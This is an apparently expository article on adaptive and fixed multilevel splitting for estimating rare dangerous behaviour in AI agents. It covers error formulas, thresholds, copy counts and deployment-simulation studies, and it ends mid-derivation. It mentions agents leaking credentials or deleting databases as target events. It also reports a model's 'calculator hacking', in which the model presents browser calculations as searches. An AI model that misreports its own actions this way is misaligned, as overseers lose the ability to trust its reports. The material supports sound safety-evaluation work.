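# Multilevel splitting for estimating rare dangerous behaviour in AI agents

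## Rare dangerous outcomes in long agent runs and the limits of direct testing

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a very rare outcome. The experimenter starts many random runs of a process, copies those that come closer to the outcome, drops the others, and multiplies the fractions of runs that passed each stage along the way. Splitting methods date back to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particle transmission. Chemists and engineers still use them for events that an ordinary simulation would almost never produce.

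Researchers have recently begun to apply rare-event estimation methods to AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. In a few of its possible runs, the agent may do serious damage. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of deleting a production database, leaking sensitive data and making an irreversible financial transaction. If such an act occurs once in 100,000 runs, ordinary testing will probably never show it. Splitting might, but applying the method to agents raises the questions of which measurable scores track an agent's progress toward a dangerous act and how a poor score affects the estimate.

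### An agent run as a random process

An agent asked to repair a failing program works in steps. At each step the model receives its context, which consists of its instructions, the task, and everything it has written and received so far. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the tokens form an action, such as a shell command. The environment runs the command and returns an observation, such as an error message. The software adds both to the context, and the next step begins. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit $T$. The full sequence of steps is called the *trajectory*, or the run.

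Write $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$ and $s_t$ for the condition of the environment (its files, running processes and remote services). One step then looks like this:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim E(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's distribution over actions $a_t$, and $E$ is the environment's response, which includes the observation $o_t$. Both the actions and the responses can be random, so two attempts at the same task usually produce different trajectories.

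The theory of splitting deals with processes whose next step depends only on the present state, a condition called the Markov property. Whether an agent has this property depends on what counts as the state. Suppose two runs have reached step 60 and the agent has just received the message "permission denied" in both, but in one run it found an administrator's password at step 5. The probabilities of the next actions may differ greatly between the runs, although the latest observation is the same. As Yang and colleagues point out for text in general, a language model draws each token from a distribution that depends on everything before it.

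The fix is to define the state as the pair $X_t = (h_t, s_t)$, where $h_t$ is the whole history and $s_t$ is the condition of the environment. The next step then depends on $X_t$ alone, more or less by definition, because $X_t$ includes everything that could influence it. The state must include the environment because a file that the agent has not yet opened is absent from the context but still determines what the agent will see on opening it. Some agent software replaces old parts of the context with a summary when the context grows too long. The process remains Markov as long as the recorded history includes the summary.

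However, such a state almost never recurs. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, a small older model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible outputs of ten tokens. Nobody can list all the states of a real agent and attach a probability of disaster to each, so testers can only sample them.

### The dangerous event and its probability

A *dangerous event* is an outcome defined precisely enough to determine whether it occurred in any complete trajectory. "The agent sends the contents of the credentials file to an address outside the company network before step 200" meets this standard, while "the agent behaves badly" is too vague. A program can check the first example from the logs. For events that a program cannot recognise, evaluators use a *judge*, which is a model or classifier that reads the trajectory and labels it. The probability $p$ is the share of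 runs in which the event would occur if the agent were run an unlimited number of times.

This number means little until the evaluator specifies the conditions it applies to, starting with the distribution of tasks. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every task carries that risk, or that one task in a thousand carries a risk of 1 in 100 and the rest carry none. The difference matters to whoever has to prevent the event, but $p$ is the same in both cases. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat the probability as a property of the model together with the distribution of prompts, and they warn readers not to take their figures as rates in actual use.

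The environment matters in an equally plain way, since an agent cannot leak a credentials file that does not exist.

The sampling settings determine how much randomness there is within a run. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so all the randomness in their work comes from the prompt. Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the tokens. Both teams could be right even though they would report different probabilities for the same model and behaviour.

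Finally, $p$ depends on the horizon $T$, the number of steps the agent may take. If every step had the same small chance $q$ of the event, the chance over a whole run would be $1-(1-q)^T$, or roughly $qT$, so doubling the step limit would about double $p$. In real agents the chance varies from step to step, but we still cannot infer the rate for 500-step runs from a rate measured over 50 steps.

### Direct sampling and its error

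The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to run the agent $n$ times independently, count the number $K$ of runs in which the event occurs, and report $\hat p = K/n$. This is *direct sampling*, also called naive or direct Monte Carlo.

We can judge an estimator by the estimates it would give if we repeated the whole experiment many times, with $n$ fresh runs each time. The estimator is *unbiased* if the average of these estimates over many repetitions equals the true probability $p$. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) write this as $\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p$ in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The *variance* measures the scatter of the estimates as their average squared distance from their own mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as $p$. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has a bias and no variance,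 while one that reads two kilos too heavy or too light equally often has variance and no bias.

Direct sampling is unbiased, and its variance takes only a few lines to derive. Score each run 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The average score is $p$. The squared distance from that average is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$, and $p^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the variance of one score is

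$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent runs add up, so the count $K$ has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The *relative error* is the standard deviation as a fraction of the true probability:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of dangerous events in the test, and for rare events the relative error depends almost entirely on it. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected events. At $p$ = 1 in 100,000 that takes 10 million runs, the figure *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives for a probability of this size. Liu and colleagues mention only a million samples for the same rarity, which corresponds to ten expected events and a relative error of about 32%. At ten minutes a run,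 10 million runs would take 190 years of machine time.

When $np$ is small, an unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but no single repetition gives an estimate close to $p$. For example, if $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and $n$ is 5,000, the expected number of events is 0.05. In about 95% of repetitions no event occurs and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others exactly one event occurs and the estimate is 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the true value.

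### What a clean test rules out

An evaluator who sees no dangerous event in $n$ runs can still say something about $p$. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all $n$ independent runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean test leaves standing at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

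Any higher rate would have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such tests. The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the judge detects every event.

For 5,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, 5,000 runs will all be clean 95% of the time, but that result excludes only rates at least sixty times higher than the true one. Even an agent that caused the event once in 2,000 runs on average would pass the same test about 8% of the time.

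The table gives the same arithmetic for other rates.

| True rate $p$ | Chance that 5,000 runs are all clean | Clean runs needed to exclude this rate at 95% confidence | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 99.5% | 3 million | 100 million |

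### Why such small rates matter

A dangerous behaviour that occurs in only 1 in 100,000 agent runs can still occur often when agents are widely used. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI now includes always-on agents in its $20-a-month plan. If, for illustration, one user in a hundred started one agent run a week, there would be 12 million runs and about 120 dangerous events every week. A test of 5,000 runs is 2,400 times smaller than that single week of use. Agent use is also growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

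OpenAI has taken a step towards testing at the scale of deployment with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Judges then label the replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast of the rate after release. Statistically, this is direct sampling with real traffic as the task distribution.

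Simulating deployment predicts behaviour fairly well when the behaviour is not too rare. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, many of which occurred at rates of a few to a few dozen per 100,000 replies, and report that their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which a bigger sample would not remove.

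However, the method finds too few cases of very rare behaviour to estimate its rate. OpenAI says that, in its experiments, one cannot expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, even 700,000 replies would contain only three or four cases, giving a relative error above 50%. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance is a little under 10%. Eshra and colleagues describe this as a loss of resolution.

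Discovering a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for takes even more evidence. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched a sample of roughly 700,000 items from its real traffic for new types of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only new types more frequent than 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The $3/n$ bound for the same sample would be about 1 in 230,000, but it applies only to a single event that the evaluator has defined in advance and can recognise from one occurrence.

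Agents make this harder because Deployment Simulation regenerates one reply per conversation, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues extended the method to about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff, using a second language model to simulate the tools. But observing no instances of an event in 120,000 such runs would exclude only rates above 1 in 40,000. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample situations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the oversampling. Other researchers extrapolate from less rare cases, or use importance sampling, which means drawing from a distorted version of the model and reweighting the results.

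Multilevel splitting relies on the fact that a rare outcome usually has less rare stages before it. An agent that leaks credentials must first come across the file, then open it, copy its contents somewhere, and eventually send them out. Suppose there are five such stages, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. The full sequence then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is impractical to measure directly, but a thousand runs are enough to measure each one-in-ten fraction to within about 10%. So the experimenter saves the runs that reach a stage, continues many copies of each with fresh randomness, measures the fraction that reach the next stage, and multiplies the fractions at the end. This works only if such stages exist and somebody can recognise them in an unfinished run, so splitting helps very little when an agent issues a destructive command with no earlier sign.

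## Splitting at fixed thresholds

Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper dealt with problems like estimating how much radiation gets through a shield. A good shield absorbs almost every particle, so a plain simulation spends nearly all its time on particles that never reach the far side. Kahn and Harris split a particle in two whenever it moved into a more important region, gave each copy half the original weight, and simulated the copies independently from then on. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, quote this rule as the essence of the method. The rule first appeared in the National Bureau of Standards' *Monte Carlo method*, the proceedings of a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles.

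According to L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, particle transport was still the main use of splitting half a century later, but other fields had also taken it up. They mention a study that used it to estimate how often aircraft come too close together when the pilots are responsible for keeping their distance. In the 1990s, M. and J. Villén-Altamirano revived the method for computer and telephone networks, where the rare event is typically an overflowing buffer. They called their version RESTART, for "repetitive simulation trials after reaching thresholds", and presented it in *Restart* (1994) as a straightforward way to simulate rare events quickly. They also gave a rough analysis of its efficiency, but *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (1996) notes that a thorough one was still missing. Glasserman and colleagues supplied it by treating the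 copied runs as a population that grows or shrinks from one threshold to the next.

### The product formula

Splitting needs a *progress score*, a number $\phi(X_t)$ that the evaluator can compute from the state of an unfinished run. The score should rise as the run gets closer to the dangerous event. For the agent that might leak credentials, it could be the furthest stage the agent has reached: 1 for coming across the file, 2 for opening it, 3 for copying the contents, 4 for writing an outgoing message that includes them, and 5 for sending the message.

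The evaluator then picks *thresholds* $\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \dots < \ell_m$. Let $D_k$ be the event that the score reaches at least $\ell_k$ at some point before the run ends, and define the last threshold so that $D_m$ is the dangerous event itself. A run that reaches a high threshold has also reached all the lower ones, even if it jumped over several of them in a single step. The events are therefore nested, and the probability $p$ of the dangerous event is a product:

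$$p = P(D_1)\,P(D_2 \mid D_1)\cdots P(D_m \mid D_{m-1}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m$$

Each factor $p_k$ is the chance that a run reaches threshold $k$, given that it has reached threshold $k-1$. The formula is exact for any score and any thresholds, as long as every dangerous run crosses all of the thresholds.

To estimate $p_3$, for example, the evaluator needs many runs that have just reached threshold 2. The state in which a run first crosses a threshold is its *entry state*. Entry states vary a great deal. In one run, the agent may open the credentials file at step 8 while debugging a login error, and in another it may do so at step 150 after a long search. Nobody can write down the distribution of entry states, so splitting uses the ones that earlier runs have reached.

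### Fixed effort and fixed splitting

In the *fixed-effort* form, the evaluator decides in advance how many runs to make in each stage. With $N$ runs per stage, the procedure goes like this:

1. Start $N$ independent runs from the beginning of the task. Stop each one when it crosses the first threshold or when it ends. Save a snapshot, meaning a complete copy of the agent and its environment, at each crossing. If $R_1$ runs cross, the estimate of $p_1$ is $\hat p_1 = R_1/N$.
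2. Choose $N$ starting states from the $R_1$ snapshots, using most of them several times. Continue each copy with fresh randomness until it crosses the second threshold or ends. If $R_2$ copies cross, then $\hat p_2 = R_2/N$.
3. Repeat this for every remaining threshold. If no run crosses at some stage, stop and report zero.
4. Multiply the fractions: $\hat p = \hat p_1 \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_m$.

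Suppose $N$ is 1,000 and the five stages of the credentials example produce 97, 112, 88, 121 and 104 crossings. The estimate is then 0.097 × 0.112 × 0.088 × 0.121 × 0.104, or about 1.2 in 100,000.

In step 2, the evaluator can draw the 1,000 starting states at random, with replacement, from the 97 snapshots, but some snapshots will then get twenty copies and others three by chance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend spreading the copies as evenly as possible. Here, 30 snapshots, picked at random, would get eleven copies each, and the other 67 would get ten. Both methods are unbiased, but the even spread has smaller variance.

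In the *fixed-splitting* form, the evaluator instead fixes a number $c$, and every run that crosses a threshold continues as $c$ copies. The number of runs in the next stage therefore depends on how many cross. As in Kahn and Harris's rule, each copy carries $1/c$ of the weight of the run it came from. With $N$ starting runs and $m$ stages, there are $m-1$ rounds of copying, and the estimate is the number of dangerous events divided by $N c^{m-1}$. If 1,000 starting runs with ten copies per crossing produce 100 dangerous events in the fifth and final stage, the estimate is 100 in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000.

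Fixed effort can require more storage than fixed splitting. Under fixed effort, the evaluator doesn't know how many copies each snapshot needs until the whole stage has finished, and so has to keep every snapshot from that stage. With fixed splitting, the evaluator can follow one run to its end, then its most recent copies, then the earlier ones, and never has to store more than one snapshot per threshold. The difference matters if a snapshot includes a virtual machine's disk.

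RESTART is a variant of fixed splitting for scores that can fall as well as rise. When a run crosses a threshold upwards, it splits into a fixed number of copies, one of which counts as the original. If any other copy drops back below the threshold where it was created, the simulation deletes it. The original continues even if it drops back, and splits again if it recrosses the threshold upwards. This saves the work of simulating copies that have lost their progress, but the copies share more of their history, which adds variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues conclude that neither RESTART nor ordinary splitting is better in every case. *An improved variant of the rare event simulation method RESTART* (Villén-Altamirano, 2019) describes a later version in which copies can fall several thresholds before they are cut, and the one path that continues takes over their weight. If the score records the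 furthest stage reached, as in the credentials example, it never falls, so RESTART is the same as fixed splitting.

Abandoning runs that look hopeless also saves computing time, since in most applications much of that time goes into following failed runs to their end. In their experiments with queues, Glasserman and colleagues discarded any path whose queue had become ten places shorter than at the path's start. This introduced a small bias, because such a path occasionally recovers. But in the rarest case they tried, it let them complete 3.4 times as many repetitions in the same time and cut the error from 22% to 12%. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe ways to abandon runs without bias. For example, the simulation can stop an unpromising run with probability 2/3 and triple its weight if it survives.

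### Why the estimate is unbiased

The estimate is right on average even though the experimenter copies the most alarming runs and drops the rest. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove this by induction over the stages. A version of the argument that tracks the runs' weights covers both forms of the algorithm.

Let $u(x)$, the *committor*, be the probability that the dangerous event occurs in a run that has reached state $x$, given the steps that remain. It equals $p$ at the start of the task, 1 once the event has occurred, and 0 if the run has ended without it. The evaluator does not know the committor and never needs to calculate it.

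At any point in the experiment, multiply the weight of each current run by its committor and add up the results:

$$M = \sum_i w_i\, u(x_i)$$

The $N$ starting runs each have weight $1/N$, so $M$ equals $p$ at the start.

The first is that runs move forward. A run in state $x$ continues until it crosses the next threshold or ends. It may land in a state with a higher or lower committor, but the average committor over the states where it could land is $u(x)$, by the rules of conditional probability. So moving forward leaves the expected value of $M$ unchanged.

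The second is copying. Fixed splitting replaces a run of weight $w$ with $c$ copies of weight $w/c$, which leaves the total weight exactly the same. Fixed effort replaces $R_k$ entry states of equal weight $w$ with $N$ starting states, each of weight $wR_k/N$. Each entry state receives $N/R_k$ copies on average, so the expected total weight of its copies is still $w$.

The expected value of $M$ is therefore still $p$ at the end of the experiment. By then every surviving run has reached the dangerous event and has a committor of 1, so $M$ equals the total weight of these runs, which is the estimate $\hat p$. So $\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p$.

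In this argument, the progress score only determines where copying takes place. The estimator would therefore be unbiased even if the score were the length of the agent's last message, as long as the top threshold was still the dangerous event itself. However, a poor score increases the variance of the estimates, sometimes so much that splitting does worse than direct sampling.

The argument holds only if each stage starts from entry states that runs actually reached, and each entry state has the same expected number of copies. Suppose an evaluator continues only the 20 of the 97 snapshots that seem most worrying. If those 20 really are more dangerous than the others, the estimate will be too high on average. Adding a hand-written snapshot because no run got far enough also makes the estimate too high on average. Every dangerous run must also cross all the thresholds, because the estimate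 leaves out any leak that bypasses them.

### The error of the estimate

To see how the errors of several stages combine, L'Ecuyer and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the stage estimates are independent and each $R_k$ is the number of successes in $N$ trials with the same probability $p_k$. The variance of such a fraction is $p_k(1-p_k)/N$, just as for direct sampling, so its average square is

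$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_k^2] = p_k^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{N} = p_k^2\left(1 + \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}\right)$$

Because the stages are independent, the average square of the product is the product of these terms. Subtracting $p^2$ gives the variance, and dividing by $p^2$ gives the squared relative error:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat p]}{p^2} = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\left(1 + \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}\right) - 1 \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}$$

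The approximation drops the products of small terms. When all stages have the same pass rate, it is accurate if $N$ is much larger than $(m-1)(1-p_k)/p_k$.

In the five-stage example, $p$ is 1 in 100,000, each $p_k$ is 0.1 and $N$ is 1,000. Each stage contributes 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The five contributions add up to 0.045, and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 21%. Without the approximation, the result is 21.4%. The condition on $N$ is met, since 1,000 is much larger than 36.

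The experiment takes 5,000 runs, of which 4,000 begin partway through the task and so use less compute than a full run. Direct sampling would need $np = 1/0.045 \approx 22$ expected events for the same accuracy, or about 2.2 million full runs.

The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider a probability of $10^{-20}$, split into twenty stages of 0.1 with 1,000 runs in each. By the same formula, these 20,000 runs give a relative error of 42%. Direct sampling would need more than $10^{20}$ runs to match that. In one of their tests, on two queues in a row with an overflow probability of about 1.3 in a billion, splitting reduced the variance per run from about $10^{-9}$ to about $10^{-16}$. That comparison counts one run in every stage as a single splitting run, so each splitting run takes more work than a direct one.

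These calculations assume that all entry states at a threshold have the same chance of reaching the next one. L'Ecuyer and colleagues call their setting oversimplified for this reason. If only a few of the 97 snapshots can lead to the next threshold, a thousand copies of them provide much less information than a thousand independent trials, and the true error is larger than the formula gives. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues demonstrate in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that this risk is greatest when the thresholds do not follow the most likely route to the event.

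An evaluator should therefore measure the error as well as calculate it. This is easy under fixed splitting, because each starting run and its descendants form a family that is independent of the others. Glasserman and colleagues treat each family as one observation and estimate the error from the spread between families. Fixed effort mixes the families whenever it draws new starting states from the common pool, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole experiment several times and compare the results.

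The formula also helps divide a budget between unequal stages. Suppose the pass rates are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, which again multiply to 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error rises to 35%, and the last stage accounts for about four fifths of the squared error. The best division gives each stage a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p_k)/p_k}$. Here the last stage would get about 2,600 of the 5,000 runs and the first about 260, which reduces the relative error to 27%. Gupta and Juneja (2026), in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*, derive a similar square-root rule for paths that split at fixed times, which assigns more paths where the process adds more variance.

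### Too many copies and too few

Fixed splitting works well only if the number of copies suits the pass rate. On average, a run that crosses a threshold has $c\,p_k$ copies that cross the next one. The population grows at every stage if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Glasserman and colleagues show that the best choice for very rare events is about $1/p_k$ copies, so that on average one copy crosses the next threshold and the population stays roughly constant.

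A wrong guess about the pass rate can make the number of runs grow or shrink sharply. Suppose an evaluator expects a pass rate of 0.1 and so makes ten copies at each crossing, starting from 1,000 runs. If the true rate is 0.3, the population triples at each threshold and reaches 81,000 runs in the fifth stage, for a total of 121,000 runs instead of the expected 5,000. If the true rate is 0.03, the later stages have about 300, 90, 27 and 8 runs, and the expected number of dangerous events at the end is 0.24. At least three out of four such experiments would then give an estimated probability of zero.

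Glasserman and colleagues tested this on a model of a service station with a true overflow probability of 5.68 × 10⁻¹³. They placed a threshold at every second position in a queue of 40, giving twenty stages, and ran each setting for about 500 seconds of computer time. They calculated that the ideal number of copies was about 4.1.

| Copies per crossing | Estimate (× 10⁻¹³) | Reported relative error |
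|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none available |
| 3 | 5.44 | ±15.7% |
| 4 | 5.49 | ±5.0% |
| 5 | 5.40 | ±10% |
| 6 | 4.92 | ±33% |
| 7 | 15.2 | ±131% |

With two copies per crossing, the population roughly halved at each threshold and died out. With seven, a few enormous families of runs took up the computing time. In another case from the same experiments, 490,000 starting runs finished within the time limit with five copies per crossing, but only 1,150 did with eight. Thousands of descendants of one starting run are a poor substitute for new starting runs because they share the same early history.

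The ideal number of copies is rarely a whole number, and the effect of rounding can build up over many stages. In one case with forty thresholds, the ideal was 2.33 copies. When Glasserman and colleagues rounded this to two, only about 0.001 paths per starting run survived to the top. They then made three copies a third of the time and two copies otherwise, which raised the average number of survivors to 0.44 and reduced the error from about 20% to 6%. The estimate remains unbiased because the weights use the average number of copies.

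Fixed effort keeps the number of runs from exploding, because the evaluator sets how many start at each stage. L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer it for this reason, although fixed splitting is slightly better for extremely rare events if the evaluator knows the ideal number of copies. Fixed effort seems safer for an agent whose pass rates are unknown and whose runs cost money.

Extinction can still happen under fixed effort if the stages are too small. With 1,000 runs per stage and a pass rate of 0.1, the chance that no run crosses a given threshold is negligible. With 20 runs per stage, that chance is 12%, and a five-stage experiment produces an estimate of zero about 48% of the time. The estimator is still unbiased, because the nonzero estimates are too high on average, but an evaluator who gets a zero learns very little about the agent.

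### How many stages to use

With few thresholds each stage is itself a rare event, while with many thresholds a limited budget leaves few runs for each stage. If the total budget is $B$ runs, divided equally, then $N = B/m$, and with equal pass rates $p_k = p^{1/m}$ the squared relative error becomes

$$\frac{m^2}{B}\left(p^{-1/m} - 1\right)$$

The table applies this to a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a budget of 5,000 runs.

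| Stages | Pass rate per stage | Runs per stage | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 447% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1,667 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 21% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 714 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 500 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 250 | 25% |

One extra threshold removes most of the error, and results are nearly the same for four to ten stages. L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend $-\ln(p)/2$ stages, or about six when $p$ is 1 in 100,000. This corresponds to a pass rate of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Their derivation leaves out the factor $1-p_k$, and including it raises the best pass rate to about 0.2. They also report that the inventors of RESTART later advised using a pass rate of 1/2 with two copies per crossing.

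If the budget is not fixed, adding stages with the same number of runs lowers the error towards a limit. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the lowest variance that splitting can achieve as $p^2 \ln(1/p)$ divided by the number of runs per stage. When $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and each stage has 1,000 runs, the relative error at this limit is about 11%, half that of the five-stage design. Getting close to the limit takes a very large number of thresholds.

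For an agent, the exact number of stages will probably matter less than whether the evaluator can place the thresholds between them at all. A score with five possible values allows at most five thresholds, and one of the steps between them may have a pass rate of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator then needs a finer score for that step or many more runs there. To place thresholds on a finer score at equal pass rates, the evaluator must also estimate those rates roughly beforehand. The evaluator can do this with a small pilot experiment and then keep the thresholds fixed in the main one, so the estimate remains unbiased. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the runs' scores to set the thresholds during the experiment.

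## Adaptive multilevel splitting: thresholds set by the runs themselves

An evaluator who wants equal pass rates does not know where to put the thresholds at the start of an experiment. Suppose a judge rates unfinished runs from 0 to 100 by how close the agent seems to leaking the credentials. One run in three might reach a score of 40, or only one in 3,000. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, warns that splitting may perform very poorly if the thresholds are badly placed.

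In 2007, Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader proposed a solution called *adaptive multilevel splitting*. The evaluator chooses the pass rate and uses the runs' scores to set the thresholds, rather than choosing the thresholds and measuring the pass rates. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2019) lists applications in molecular dynamics, nuclear physics and the study of turbulence. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025) uses the method to price financial options that pay out only if something unlikely happens, and reports using up to 200 times less computation than direct sampling.

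### The algorithm

The evaluator chooses the number of runs $N$, the minimum number $k$ to replace in each round, and a target score $\ell^*$ that every dangerous run exceeds. A run's *peak* is the highest score it reaches before it ends. The version below comes from *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) and is for processes that move in separate steps, as an agent does.

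1. Make $N$ independent runs from the beginning of the task to the end, and record the peak of each.
2. Rank the runs by peak. The $k$-th lowest peak, $Z$, is the new threshold. If $Z$ is above $\ell^*$, go to step 6.
3. Remove every run whose peak is $Z$ or lower. The number removed, $K$, is usually $k$, but it is larger if several runs tie at $Z$. If this removes all $N$ runs, stop and report zero.
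4. Replace each removed run. To do so, pick one of the $N-K$ survivors at random, copy it up to and including the first step at which its score rose above $Z$, and continue the copy to the end of the task with fresh randomness. The survivors themselves stay as they are.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new set of $N$ runs.
6. Count the runs in the final set that contain the dangerous event. If there are $d$ of them and $Q$ rounds of replacement took place, the estimate is

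$$\hat p = \left(1-\frac{K_1}{N}\right)\left(1-\frac{K_2}{N}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{K_Q}{N}\right)\times\frac{d}{N}$$

Each factor in brackets is the fraction of runs that survived a round. The last factor is needed because a run may exceed the target score without the dangerous event occurring. For example, the judge might give a score of 95 to a run in which the agent drafts the incriminating message and then deletes it.

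In a toy case with $N=5$ and $k=1$, the runs peak at 12, 18, 25, 31 and 47. The first threshold is 12. The evaluator removes the run that peaked there and picks a survivor at random, say the one that peaked at 31. That run's score first rose above 12 at step 9, when it jumped to 16. A new run copies its first nine steps, continues differently from step 10, and peaks at 22. The five peaks are now 18, 22, 25, 31 and 47, the running product is 4/5, and the next threshold is 18. After ten such rounds the product is $(4/5)^{10}$, or about 0.11, so roughly one run in nine would exceed the tenth threshold.

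The evaluator cannot know beforehand where a run will have to be cut. But the first step above any threshold is a step at which the run's score exceeds all its earlier scores, so saving a snapshot at each new high is enough. This can still take much more storage than saving one snapshot per fixed threshold.

Ties can occur even with a finely graded score. A copy includes the step where the survivor first rose above $Z$. If the survivor peaked at that step and the copy never climbs higher, the two runs have the same peak. The evaluator must remove all tied runs together, since removing only some of them biases the estimate. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids ties by redrawing the crossing step until it lands above the threshold. This variant needs a score so fine that two draws practically never give the same value.

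When the score is coarse, many runs tie, and the evaluator removes all the runs tied at the lowest score together. Suppose the score is the furthest of the five stages reached in the credentials example, and the evaluator sets $N=1{,}000$ and $k=1$. About 900 runs never come across the file, so they tie at zero and are all removed in the first round. The same thing happens at the next stage. The procedure becomes splitting at fixed thresholds with a pass rate of about 0.1, whatever value of $k$ the evaluator chose. Adaptive splitting therefore needs a fine-grained score to place thresholds well, because it can only choose among the values the score takes.

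### Replacing one run at a time

The case $k=1$, often called the last-particle algorithm, has an exact error formula under idealized conditions. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, assume that peaks vary continuously, so there are no ties, and that each replacement is drawn independently from all the runs that would exceed the threshold. Copied trajectories meet the second condition if the score ranks states exactly as the committor does and rises without jumping past thresholds. All entry states at a threshold are then equally dangerous, so it does not matter which survivor the evaluator copies.

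The derivation first converts peaks to a more convenient scale. Let $S(z)$ be the probability that a run peaks above $z$, and define the *rarity* of a peak $z$ as $-\ln S(z)$. A peak that one run in ten exceeds has a rarity of 2.3. The target has a rarity of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the fraction of runs that exceed it, all of which are dangerous in this setting. A run's rarity exceeds $r$ with probability $e^{-r}$, so rarity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

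The lowest of $N$ such rarities is $1/N$ on average. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the distances by which the survivors and the replacement exceed the threshold again follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Each round therefore raises the threshold by an independent amount with the same distribution and mean $1/N$. The number of rounds $J$ needed to reach a rarity of $-\ln p$ then has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = -N\ln p$.

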